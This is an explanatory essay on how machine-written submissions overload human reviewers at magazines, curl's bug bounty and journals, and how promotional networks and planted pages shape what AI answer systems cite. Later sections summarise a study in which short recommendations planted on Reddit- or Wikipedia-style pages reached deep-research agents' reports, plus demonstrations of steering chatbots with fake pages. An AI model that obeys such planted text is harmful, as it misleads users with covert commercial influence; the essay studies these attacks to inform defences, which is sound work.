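The second reading is therefore more convincing for large platforms, which have private data on accounts and can pay for models to read what they host. The evidence is much stronger for video than for web search, where Google has published nothing comparable. The first reading fits small websites better, because they often have little information besides the text, and the free tools for judging it can stop working when a new model comes out.

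## What happens where people must read every submission?

Ranking doesn't protect an editor who promises to consider every story, because somebody has to open a story to see that it is worthless. The same is true for volunteers who check reports of security flaws and for moderators who approve comments. Kyle Kingsbury, the Mastodon moderator, complains on his blog, aphyr, that he now reads more spam and that each message takes longer to check. Either change can overload a reviewer.

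### Why a small increase can overwhelm a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer can handle an average of $\mu$ items a day, and an average of $\lambda$ arrive. If arrivals and handling times both vary at random, the average delay between an item's arrival and the decision on it, in days, is

$$\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}$$

For a reviewer who can handle ten items a day, this gives:

| Arrivals per day | Average delay | Average number of items waiting or in hand |
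|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |
| More than 10 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Going from five arrivals a day to nine adds less than a day to the delay, but going from nine to 9.9 adds nine days. The reviewer can't save spare time from quiet days, so a busy day creates a backlog, and at 9.9 arrivals a day there is hardly any spare time to clear it. At 12 arrivals a day, two more than the reviewer can handle, the backlog grows by about 60 items a month. These figures are long-run averages, and real reviewers who fall behind can skim or work late, but only for a while.

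Longer review times add to a reviewer's workload just as more submissions do. Suppose a reviewer has 100 minutes a day and spends ten on each item. If six honest items and three pieces of spam arrive each day, they take 90 minutes. If the spam becomes fluent enough to need 15 minutes apiece, the same nine items take 105 minutes and a backlog starts to grow.

Gwern's *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* proposes that writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it. When writing was slow, comments mostly met this standard without enforcement.

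### Clarkesworld

The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld pays 12 cents a word and accepts stories from anyone. Its editor, Neil Clarke, had long received some plagiarised stories, including ones reworded by software, but they were easy to spot and a minor nuisance. In mid-February 2023, *A Concerning Trend* (Clarke, 2023) reported that 38% of that month's submissions had led to bans. On 20 February, more than 50 stories arrived before noon, and Clarke closed submissions. He told Kotaku (2023) that he would otherwise have been playing whack-a-mole all day.

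The increase was smaller than the reaction suggests. According to Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions* (2023), the magazine usually received about 1,100 stories a month, and that February it received about 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones within a few weeks. If that took three weeks, stories were arriving about one and a half times as fast as usual. A team already using more than two-thirds of its capacity could not keep up with that. Clarke also wrote that the machine-written stories were easy to reject, so the problem at that point was their number, not the time each one took.

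Clarke reopened submissions in March 2023 with his own software, which diverts suspicious stories into a second queue that only he reads. He bans a sender only when he is certain, and moves misjudged stories back to the main queue. The magazine has since published some of them. The second queue keeps a surge from delaying everybody else, though Clarke says its purpose is not to save time. The magazine has stayed open through much worse surges than the one that closed it. A writer whose story the software wrongly diverts may wait from a few extra hours to a couple of weeks.

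Clarke (2026), in *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*, counted 14,805 submissions in 2025, or 1,233 a month, not including those that led to bans. That was about 130 a month more than in 2024. The number he considered suspicious rose by about the same amount, so suspicious stories account for essentially all the growth. Many now seem to be partly machine-written, which makes them harder to judge. When he is unsure, he rejects the story and flags its author for extra scrutiny. He believes none of these stories would have got any further anyway. He may be right, but he cannot independently check which authors were honest.

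Clarke had been holding short submission periods for stories in other languages, with good results, but he has paused them because of the time he spends on machine-written stories.

Other magazines had similar trouble. According to Wildhouse Publishing's *AI and book publishing* (2026), The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction temporarily closed its online submissions a few months after Clarkesworld did, more closures followed, and some editors turned to writers they already trusted.

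### curl's reports went from false to true

curl is a free program for transferring data that runs on perhaps 30 billion devices and systems. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has written about its security reports for years, in posts such as *The pressure*. From April 2019, curl offered rewards to people who found security flaws. It paid out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, and for several years more than 15% of reports turned out to be real. In 2025 that fell below 5%, so the maintainers had to read more than 20 reports to find one real flaw, where they had once read fewer than seven.

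A fluent but false report could take a long time to disprove. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025* mentions one report of 736 lines. Some senders may have been sincere, since a person who can't read the code can't tell that a model has invented a flaw in it.

The first remedies did little. According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. People he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying for reports, and by late February far fewer were coming in.

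Money was probably a large part of the attraction, but it can't be the whole explanation, because comparable projects that also paid, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had seen no real increase. curl had also changed the website it used to take reports, which may have put some people off.

In March the project went back to the old website, still without rewards, and again received many reports. The number doubled while the share that proved real returned to 15% or 16%, according to a summary of Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). With twice as many reports, each at least three times as likely to be real, the project had at least six times as many real vulnerabilities to fix. By May it was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Maintainers of more than 20 other open-source projects told Stenberg (2026), for *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, that they were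 seeing the same thing.

A real report takes more work than a false one, because somebody has to write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish an advisory. Stenberg was spending nearly all his days on this work, and his wife became worried about his hours for the first time. Every report curl has received in recent months involved AI, but in *curl on OSS-Scanner* Stenberg objects to calling them slop, because most are accurate. A filter that rejected machine-written reports would have rejected one from a scanner run by Anthropic that led to the fix for one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time.

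The curl maintainers then stopped taking reports during July 2026. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) describes immediate relief and almost no drawbacks, though he could not rule out that attackers had benefited. A pause gives people a rest but doesn't slow the arrival of reports afterwards. The first report came 30 minutes after curl reopened in August.

Since 26 October the project has asked people to report less serious flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them. It has also tightened its definition of a vulnerability. In November Anthropic's scanning scheme, which curl had asked to join, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and dismissed four. So 41 of the 45 reports identified real flaws, but mostly ones no user had ever run into. Stenberg is wondering whether to stay in the scheme.

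### Sincere papers that waste reviewers' time

Academic journals have a similar problem, though most of their authors are not spammers. For *More Versus Better* (2026), Gartenberg, Hasan and other editors at the management journal Organization Science ran the detector Pangram on the abstracts of nearly 7,000 submissions. The journal received 42% more papers in 2024 and 2025 than in the two years before. The baseline runs until November 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out, so the figure probably understates the change. Papers with at least some machine-written text account for nearly all of the growth.

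An editor can reject a paper immediately (desk rejection) or send it to expert reviewers. Few papers receive an invitation to revise. The table shows the results for papers submitted after ChatGPT's release, with the last column calculated from the journal's counts.

| Pangram's AI score for the abstract | Desk rejections | Invitations to revise | Papers handled per invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
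| Under 15% | 43.7% | 11.9% | 8 |
| 15–30% | 38.9% | 13.1% | 8 |
| 30–70% | 56.8% | 5.6% | 18 |
| Over 70% | 69.6% | 3.2% | 32 |

The journal has to handle about four times as many heavily machine-written papers as human-written ones to find one worth revising. But using a model may not have made the papers worse. When the researchers compared papers by the same author, heavy AI use no longer made a significant difference to the journal's decision. Perhaps the people who rely most on models would have sent weaker papers anyway, or none at all.

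To protect its reviewers, a journal can reject more papers at the desk. If submissions grow by a factor of $k$ and the reviewers can't take on any more, the desk rejection rate has to rise from $d$ to

$$1-\frac{1-d}{k}$$

In *Claude Code 32*, the economist Cunningham describes a journal that rejects 50% of its submissions. To keep publishing the same number of papers, it must reject 75% if submissions double and 90% if they grow fivefold.

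Desk rejection shifts the backlog to editors. In *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, Reiter (2026) estimates that an editor needs 10 to 15 minutes per paper, so another 100 papers a month would add 17 to 25 hours of work. Quick decisions are also less fair to unusual work. Reiter has found that editors are more likely to desk-reject his unconventional papers than his incremental ones, even though the unconventional papers may be more useful.

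Reviewers can also keep up by having a model write the review. Gartenberg and colleagues found that heavily machine-written reviews have become more common since ChatGPT, and that they focus more on theory and less on data. This change doesn't slow the queue, so a journal that tracked only its delays would not notice it.

Moderators at arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, could once screen out much of the junk by its style. Data & Society, a research institute, points out that the moderators now have to assess each paper's argument, which the site was never meant to do.

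### Bans, caps and quick deletion

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, banned ChatGPT's answers within days of its release. The moderators, whom Willison quotes, explained that people had posted thousands of answers that looked good but were often wrong, and that it took expertise to tell. Under the ban, volunteers no longer have to prove each answer wrong, but they do have to decide whether a machine wrote it. Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) still forbids all use of generative AI in posts, even to reword one's own answer.

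*Unraveling the Impact*, a study of the ban, found that answers got more upvotes afterwards, but that people posted fewer questions and answers, and fewer contributed for the first time. Some of the missing newcomers may have been the ones pasting in ChatGPT's answers, so their absence isn't entirely a loss. The site's larger problem now is a lack of questions, which Techzine reports have fallen by 78%, partly because programmers ask AI tools instead, though many users also blame hostile moderators. Stack Overflow's queue is probably much easier to manage than it was in 2022, but only because so many people have left.

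Wikipedia's editors tried to reduce the time that each item takes. Deleting an article normally involves about a week of discussion. In August 2025, editors of the English edition agreed that administrators could skip the discussion if a page had clear signs that nobody had checked a model's output, such as a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user or references to works that don't exist. Administrators can therefore remove careless pages quickly, but the rule doesn't help with a page whose author has deleted such sentences and checked that the references are real.

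In September 2023, Amazon limited people who self-publish on its site to three new titles a day. It said it had not seen a surge in new titles and was acting to prevent abuse. The limit still allows more than a thousand books a year per account, so it can hardly have hurt any honest author, and it stops only the most extreme spammers. Amazon can be this lenient because its customers see a ranked list of books and never have to look through all the new ones.

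### Who pays for the remedies?

Economists would first suggest charging a submission fee, which works for some institutions. Big Muddy Blog's *The productivity shock coming to academic publishing* (2026) reports that economics journals charge $112 on average, and that a flood of machine-written papers could therefore be very profitable for a journal. A journal that profits from the flood has less reason to stop it.

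Fees suit fiction less well. Clarkesworld would pay $600 for a 5,000-word story, which a mid-priced model can write for about eight cents, so a spammer would break even if one story in 7,500 was accepted. With a $1 fee, the spammer would need about one acceptance in 560. But only 1.2% of submissions reached the magazine's second round in 2025, so writers as a group would pay about $83 for every story that got that far. Clarke has ruled out fees because he would lose too many legitimate authors. Stenberg also rejected them, partly because collecting small payments from all over the world is a lot of work, and partly because a fee would put off some people who had found real flaws.

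A cap on total submissions keeps the number within what reviewers can read. The magazine Strange Horizons closes its submissions once it has received a set number of stories, between 300 and 1,000 in 2025, though it doesn't give AI as the reason. But spam uses up places under a cap. If 42% of submissions were machine-written, as at Clarkesworld in February 2023, spam would take about 420 of 1,000 places. It could take more, because a program can submit a story the moment the window opens.

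Screening people by where they live would have been a worse mistake. In 2023 Clarke expected some editors to block whole regions, because most of the early machine-written stories came from outside the United States. By 2025 the United States was the main source of suspicious submissions. A regional ban would have shut out honest foreign writers and missed most of the later spam.

Rules against machine-written text also affect some authors more than others. At Organization Science, heavy users of AI were more often newcomers to the field or researchers at institutions in countries where English isn't the native language. Papers from those institutions were already about 32 percentage points more likely to be desk-rejected, after controlling for AI use.

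### How far do these cases bear on web spam?

The sceptics expected institutions to adapt and keep accepting work from strangers. Clarkesworld and curl have both done so, but modest measures weren't enough. Clarke has had a second queue to read since March 2023, and curl changed how it takes reports four times in 2026. For places like these, the difference is one of kind, even though an increase in amount caused it. An extra 500 handwritten stories would also have closed Clarkesworld to submissions, but nobody sent them because writing that many bad stories was too much work for the chance of a sale.

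The cases are much weaker evidence about web search. A search engine reads pages with software, and its owner can buy more computers when there are more pages, while Clarke has only so many hours to read. Google's staff do review some sites by hand, but one decision can cover thousands of pages. The submissions that strained curl most in 2026 were not spam, so an overloaded reviewer isn't evidence that spam has increased.

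The comparison with web spam holds best for blogs and small forums. A comment that praises somebody's photograph and then links to an online game is ordinary web spam, and one moderator may be all that keeps it from readers. If the moderators of a well-established forum fall behind, spam also appears on a site that search engines trust. Removing the reward seems to have helped curl, but it helps less here. Kingsbury approves every comment by hand and tags the links so that they don't improve the linked site's search ranking. The spam keeps coming because a comment is so easy to write that a spammer has no reason to check whether it could ever earn anything.

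## What changes when AI systems read the pages?

A forum moderator can delete a spam comment before anyone else reads it. But a page that an AI answer system reads can affect what people buy even if no person ever opens it. This makes AI answer systems the most likely place to find a new kind of harm.

### From a question to an answer

Most of these systems use a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which works roughly like this:

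1. The system turns the question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine returns pages that match them.
3. Software extracts the main text of each page, and often cuts it into passages and keeps only the most relevant.
4. The system gives these passages to a language model along with the question.
5. The model writes an answer and adds links to the pages it drew on.

The passages strongly influence what the model writes, so a page can shape the answer as soon as the system retrieves it, whether or not anybody follows the link. Suppose people ask a question $Q$ times, the system retrieves a certain promotional page for a share $a$ of its answers, and reading the page raises the probability that an answer recommends the product by $b$. The page then adds

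$$Q\times a\times b$$

recommendations. If 100,000 people ask which liver tablets to buy, the system retrieves the page one time in five, and the page raises the probability by ten percentage points, that makes 2,000 extra recommendations.

### A network of promotional accounts

Some companies sell generative engine optimisation (GEO). They write promotional articles for clients and publish them where answer systems look for pages. *GEOHunter* traces one such operation in China, from the accounts that publish the articles to the answers that cite them.

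The researchers invented a company and paid a GEO vendor for two articles promoting it. The articles appeared on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts text, and on 360kuai, which belongs to the search company Qihoo 360. The accounts that published them had also promoted other clients. The researchers used a language model to pick out those clients' names, searched the platforms for more accounts that mentioned them, and repeated the process with the accounts they found. They also searched Baijiahao, a publishing platform that belongs to the search company Baidu.

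The researchers counted an account as part of the network if it had published anything since the start of 2025 and showed at least one sign of coordination, such as promoting several clients, sharing headlines about a client with another account, or posting about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. They found 3,755 such accounts and collected articles from 2,016 of them. After excluding 31 genuine news outlets, they analysed the remaining 1,985, which had published 466,357 promotional articles since 2019.

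Both counts are uncertain. Only 11% of the promotional articles name a known client in the headline, so the researchers classified the rest by their wording or by the account's history. They tested the rule for accounts against the judgement of one person, who placed 65 of 72 accounts in the network. The rule accepted 60 of those 65, but also five of the seven others. Its precision was 92.3%, hardly better than the 90.3% from accepting every account. However, the researchers estimate that they found only about two-thirds of the Bilibili accounts that such searches could reach.

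The network mostly promotes mainstream goods and services, such as bicycles, cat food and exam preparation. These accounted for 96% of the articles for lesser-known clients, whereas earlier studies of Chinese search spam found mostly gambling, counterfeit goods and unlicensed pharmacies. Bad advice could still do harm, since 17% of these articles promoted health products and 14% financial services.

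Many of the accounts pose as news outlets or experts, but the median one on Bilibili has nine followers. On the main Bilibili accounts, ranked lists and other buying recommendations grew from 16% of promotional articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025. Chinese AI assistants were adding web search over the same period, so the network may have been adapting to them.

### Did the articles change the answers?

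In October 2026 the researchers put nine questions to nine AI assistants, usually three times each. They based the questions, such as which road bikes are best, on the network's headlines. The assistants cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could open. Network accounts had written 4.5% of these pages. The share rises to 7.2% if close copies on other sites are included, and to 20% if every page that named the relevant client is included. The 20% figure is an upper limit because it includes honest reviews and news reports.

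A second test covered 14 other clients with long-running campaigns and used eight of the assistants. Answers named the client 52% of the time and a leading competitor 68% of the time. In the table, the three columns on cited pages come from the first test and the other two from the second.

| Assistant | Cited pages by network accounts | With copies | With all pages naming the client | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the leader |
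|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% | – | – |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0% | 2% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

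The researchers chose subjects that the network targets, so its share of citations would be much lower for a random question. Wenxin stands out largely because 27% of its citations came from its owner's platform, Baijiahao. The researchers accessed ChatGPT through an API that ran 2024 models, so the current version may behave differently.

The figure of nine followers describes accounts on Bilibili, but most of the accounts the assistants cited in the first test were on other platforms. They cited only four of the 391 Bilibili accounts that had written about the clients, compared with 13 of 62 on Baijiahao, where the median network account has thousands of followers. Many followers may be fake, however, and follower counts don't show how many people read the posts.

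The study measures something close to the formula's $a$, how often the assistants use the network's pages, but not $b$, the effect of those pages on an answer. Estimating $b$ would require knowing how often the assistants would have named the same clients without the articles. Some clients might have been named anyway, because they get genuine coverage or may sell good products. In the first test, answers named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page named it and 15% of the time otherwise, but a popular brand would tend to appear in both the pages and the answers even if the pages had no effect.

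Some signs suggest that the effect is limited. How often answers named a client was unrelated to the number of articles it had published in the previous year. The category mattered much more, since answers named the client at least 79% of the time in five categories and at most 17% of the time in four. With only 14 questions, even the gap between the clients and their leading competitors could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

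AI systems repeated the network's claims in some cases but not in others. The network's accounts published 1,185 articles naming one client's bicycle brand. Many ranked it as king in a supposedly traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens". Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of its three answers, but Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. When the researchers asked whether a stock-advice company was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned that a regulator had penalised it, even though the network had published articles defending the company.

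An invented product gives a cleaner test because it has no reputation apart from what the experimenter publishes. The researchers used their fictitious company to find accounts, not to run this test, but they describe a March 2026 broadcast in which China's state television did something similar. It showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best in its category within days. A BBC reporter tested chatbots with a single false web page, and the BBC concluded that misleading pages can influence AI Overviews and other major systems, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. These demonstrations show that $b$ can be large, but not how often it is. It is also unclear whether the planted pages had to rank well in ordinary search first.

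*GEOHunter* does not establish how much of the network's text is machine-written, because the researchers didn't run a detector on it. Human writers could have produced this volume. The main Bilibili accounts published about 62 promotional articles each in 2025, or about 144 a day across all 850 accounts. Demand Media's freelancers once produced 5,700 items a day. Many headlines follow shared templates, which people could also have filled in.

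### How often do AI systems cite machine-written pages?

Other researchers have run detectors on the pages that answer systems cite, without asking who published them or why. *Synthetic Sources?* used 712 questions that people had asked AI systems about politics, health and the environment. ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited 26,266 different pages in their answers. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, and the detector Pangram classified 16% of those as machine-written.

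As the comparison of Bing and Google showed, the share was highest for Copilot. It was lowest for Perplexity (9.4%) and ChatGPT (7.3%). ChatGPT's figure counts any page the researchers could not read as human-written. Assuming they were able to read the same share of ChatGPT's pages as of the whole sample, its true figure is about 10%.

Pangram may also have missed many pages. The researchers tested it on 105 recent articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI slop, and it classified 31% as human-written. If a model wrote all of those articles, correcting for a 31% miss rate would raise the overall share from 16% to about 23%.

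Many of these citations have nothing to do with spam. The flagged pages include some on Reddit, on earth.gov and in the American government's archive of medical papers. The systems' use of many obscure sources matters more for spam. Of all the sites they cited, 59% appeared only once. A filter that relies on a site's reputation has less information about such sites than about Wikipedia, the most cited site.

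For questions about products and brands, the machine-written share seems to be much higher. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) collected the pages that ChatGPT cited for about 1,000 questions and ran them through the detector GPTZero, which flagged 38.9% of the pages in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. In June it flagged 45.8% of the pages cited for questions that compare products, places or people (such as which restaurants are best in a city) and 27.5% for more general questions (such as how to improve a personal brand).

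These figures are far above the 7.3% in *Synthetic Sources?*, partly because Druck and Smith counted pages of mixed origin as machine-written. They also asked about subjects on which companies publish a lot of marketing, while questions about health or climate often lead to government sites and scientific papers. Druck and Smith work for Graphite, the agency that produced several of the counts of machine-written articles, and its clients want to appear in AI answers.

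*Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* found that, on questions about subjects such as health and money, Google's AI Overviews cited machine-written pages more often than human-written ones that the search engine had ranked equally high. Most of the difference came from citations to pages outside the retrieved search results. Ordinary ranking therefore doesn't fully determine which pages an answer cites, so a defence that only keeps pages out of the top ten could miss some cited pages.

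### When a model reads its own answers

People often ask a chatbot a question and publish the reply as an article. The same chatbot may later find the article and use it to answer the same question. Druck and Smith simulated this loop with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The researchers started with the pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for a question, and had a model write ten answers from them. The model then expanded one or more of its answers into articles without changing the substance. They added these articles to the sources, had the model write ten new answers, and repeated the process for up to 30 rounds.

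A set of answers counted as collapsed if the model gave essentially the same answer every time. For a question that compares products, all ten answers had to name the same products. For a more general question, a model had to judge every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases. The table gives the share of questions whose answers collapsed in three versions of the experiment, all run with the same OpenAI model.

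| Version | Comparisons, before | Comparisons, at the end | General questions, before | General questions, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all the sources each round | 3% | 88% | 30% | 91% |
| Replace one source each round | 3% | 88% | 21% | 95% |
| Add one article each round and search the whole pool | 2% | 77% | 32% | 75% |

Of the 1,528 simulations, which covered 1,019 questions, 79.6% ended in collapse. About 8% had already met the definition of collapse before the researchers added any articles, so the loop accounts for most of the collapses but not all. When they ran the process without adding articles, the answers did not converge.

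One question was about the best streamers on Twitch, a live video site. After five rounds, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. One streamer had gone from half of the answers to all of them, while another who had often appeared was gone. When the researchers repeated the simulation, different streamers survived, so luck partly determined which ones did.

A single added article often had a large effect because the models readily cited their own work. In one experiment, they cited 38.9% of the articles based on their own answers, compared with 9.4% of the other machine-written sources and 7.4% of the human-written ones. The articles based on their own answers also addressed the question more directly, which explains some of the gap. But a gap remained, at 38.2% to 13.3%, among sources that a model had given full marks for directness, organisation and relevance. After the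 researchers controlled for eight measures of quality, the models were still more likely to cite articles they had written from their own answers, but machine writing by itself made no difference.

The simulations are harsher than the web because nobody else publishes anything while they run, and every added article answers exactly the question the model will face next. Druck and Smith don't claim to have shown that real answer systems are collapsing, and nobody knows how often ChatGPT retrieves articles based on its own replies. The added articles promoted nothing, so the study is about a loss of variety rather than manipulation. Accuracy may still hold up, as it did when Yu and colleagues filled search results with competent machine-written pages.

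A loss of variety can still do harm, and it is content pollution even if no spammer is involved. If every answer recommends the same five products, a better sixth one may never reach customers, and anyone who asks again to check the advice will get the same list.

### Training on machine-written pages

AI systems also read web pages during training. In 2024, as Druck and Smith recount, Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose variety and eventually produce text unlike the original data. This became known as model collapse.

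Druck and Smith explain it with a die. If you roll a fair die ten times, there is a 16% chance that no 2 comes up, and a 73% chance that at least one of the six numbers is missing. A new die made to match those ten rolls can never show any number that was missing. Each further generation can lose more numbers but can't get any back.

The usual reply to concerns about model collapse is that developers keep their old data and add new pages to it, so nothing in the old data disappears from the collection, although it may become rarer. Developers can also filter out machine-written pages, but detectors miss a lot of text that people have edited or disguised. The models of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2023, even though the web now contains much more machine-written text, so there is no sign of a general collapse. Training on that text might still make models lose some rare facts or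 unusual styles, and their overall progress would hide the loss.

Spam in the training data could also affect answers that cite nothing. In *Synthetic Sources?*, 8.8% of the responses had no citations at all.

### Google's rule on AI answers

Since May 2026, Google's spam policies have defined spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", but the rule doesn't protect people who ask ChatGPT or Wenxin.

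Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* points out that Google has not said how it will enforce the rule. The article's main evidence is an experiment on research agents, which are AI systems that run many searches and write a long report. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) found that these agents repeatedly retrieve the same few pages on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, where the public writes the text. When an agent retrieved one of these pages with a short recommendation planted on it, the recommendation appeared in the agent's report 38% to 51% of the time.

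The researchers tested three open-source agents in a simulation, so the figures may not apply to commercial products. One defence they tried, leaving out everything that members of the public had written, stopped the attack but made the reports worse. Simple checks for suspicious passages, in the sources or in the finished report, were unreliable.

Google's usual penalties are also poorly suited to this problem. It can demote a page or a whole site, but demoting a busy forum because of one planted comment would bury a lot of honest advice. Its rule against exploiting another site's reputation explicitly exempts forums and comment sections. The general ban on manipulation still applies there, but Google has to recognise the manipulation before it can enforce the ban.

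Google seems to do better when a company praises itself on its own website. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, the search consultant Lily Ray examined AI Overviews for 100 searches for the best business software of various types, on three dates between April and June 2026. Many of the overviews cited lists in which a company had ranked its own product first. In 83% of those cases, the overview did not recommend that company (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*).

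A citation doesn't mean that the answer repeats the page's advice. It's hard to say how much credit Google deserves, because a little-known company might have been missing from most answers anyway, and Ray sells advice on this subject. These lists are also easy to discount, since the publisher and the winner are the same company. In the Chinese network, though, the lists are published by accounts with no visible connection to the client.

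That network also adapted after a television broadcast drew attention to it in March 2026. The number of accounts publishing promotional articles each month did not fall, but their headlines changed. Rankings fell from 50% of the main Bilibili accounts' promotional headlines in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, as the accounts turned to other formats. A filter that looked for ranked lists would have missed more and more of the articles. The shared headlines and the timing patterns continued, so a defence that judges groups of accounts would have had more evidence to use.

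### Is this old SEO with a new target?

Much of the spam that reaches AI answers is familiar from ordinary search. An answer system begins with an ordinary search, so keeping spam out of the results also partly protects the answer. Ranked product lists were common in search results by 2022, and spammers were borrowing the reputation of trusted sites before answer systems became popular. Google applied its existing rules to AI answers without adding new ones.

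A person looking at search results can compare ten pages and ignore one that looks like an advertisement. Now a program reads the pages and gives the person a single answer. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that such an answer is harder to contest and can hide the commercial influence behind its sources. A model may also mistake copies of one advertisement for independent agreement, so *GEOHunter* recommends that answer systems treat linked accounts as a single source.

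None of this requires machine-written pages. The text in the research-agent experiment was so short that the effort of writing it hardly matters. The Chinese network turned to buying recommendations when assistants began to search the web, more than a year after language models had made text easy to produce. If there is a difference in kind, it comes mainly from language models reading pages rather than writing them.

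Machine writing could still make the problem larger, because a vendor can give every account its own version of an article for almost nothing, and near-duplicate checks would miss these versions. The self-citation that Druck and Smith found is the one effect here that depends on a model having written the page. An experimenter could measure how much machine writing matters by publishing human-written and machine-written articles about invented products on similar accounts. If answer systems recommended both sets of products equally often, machine writing would matter only because it is cheap.
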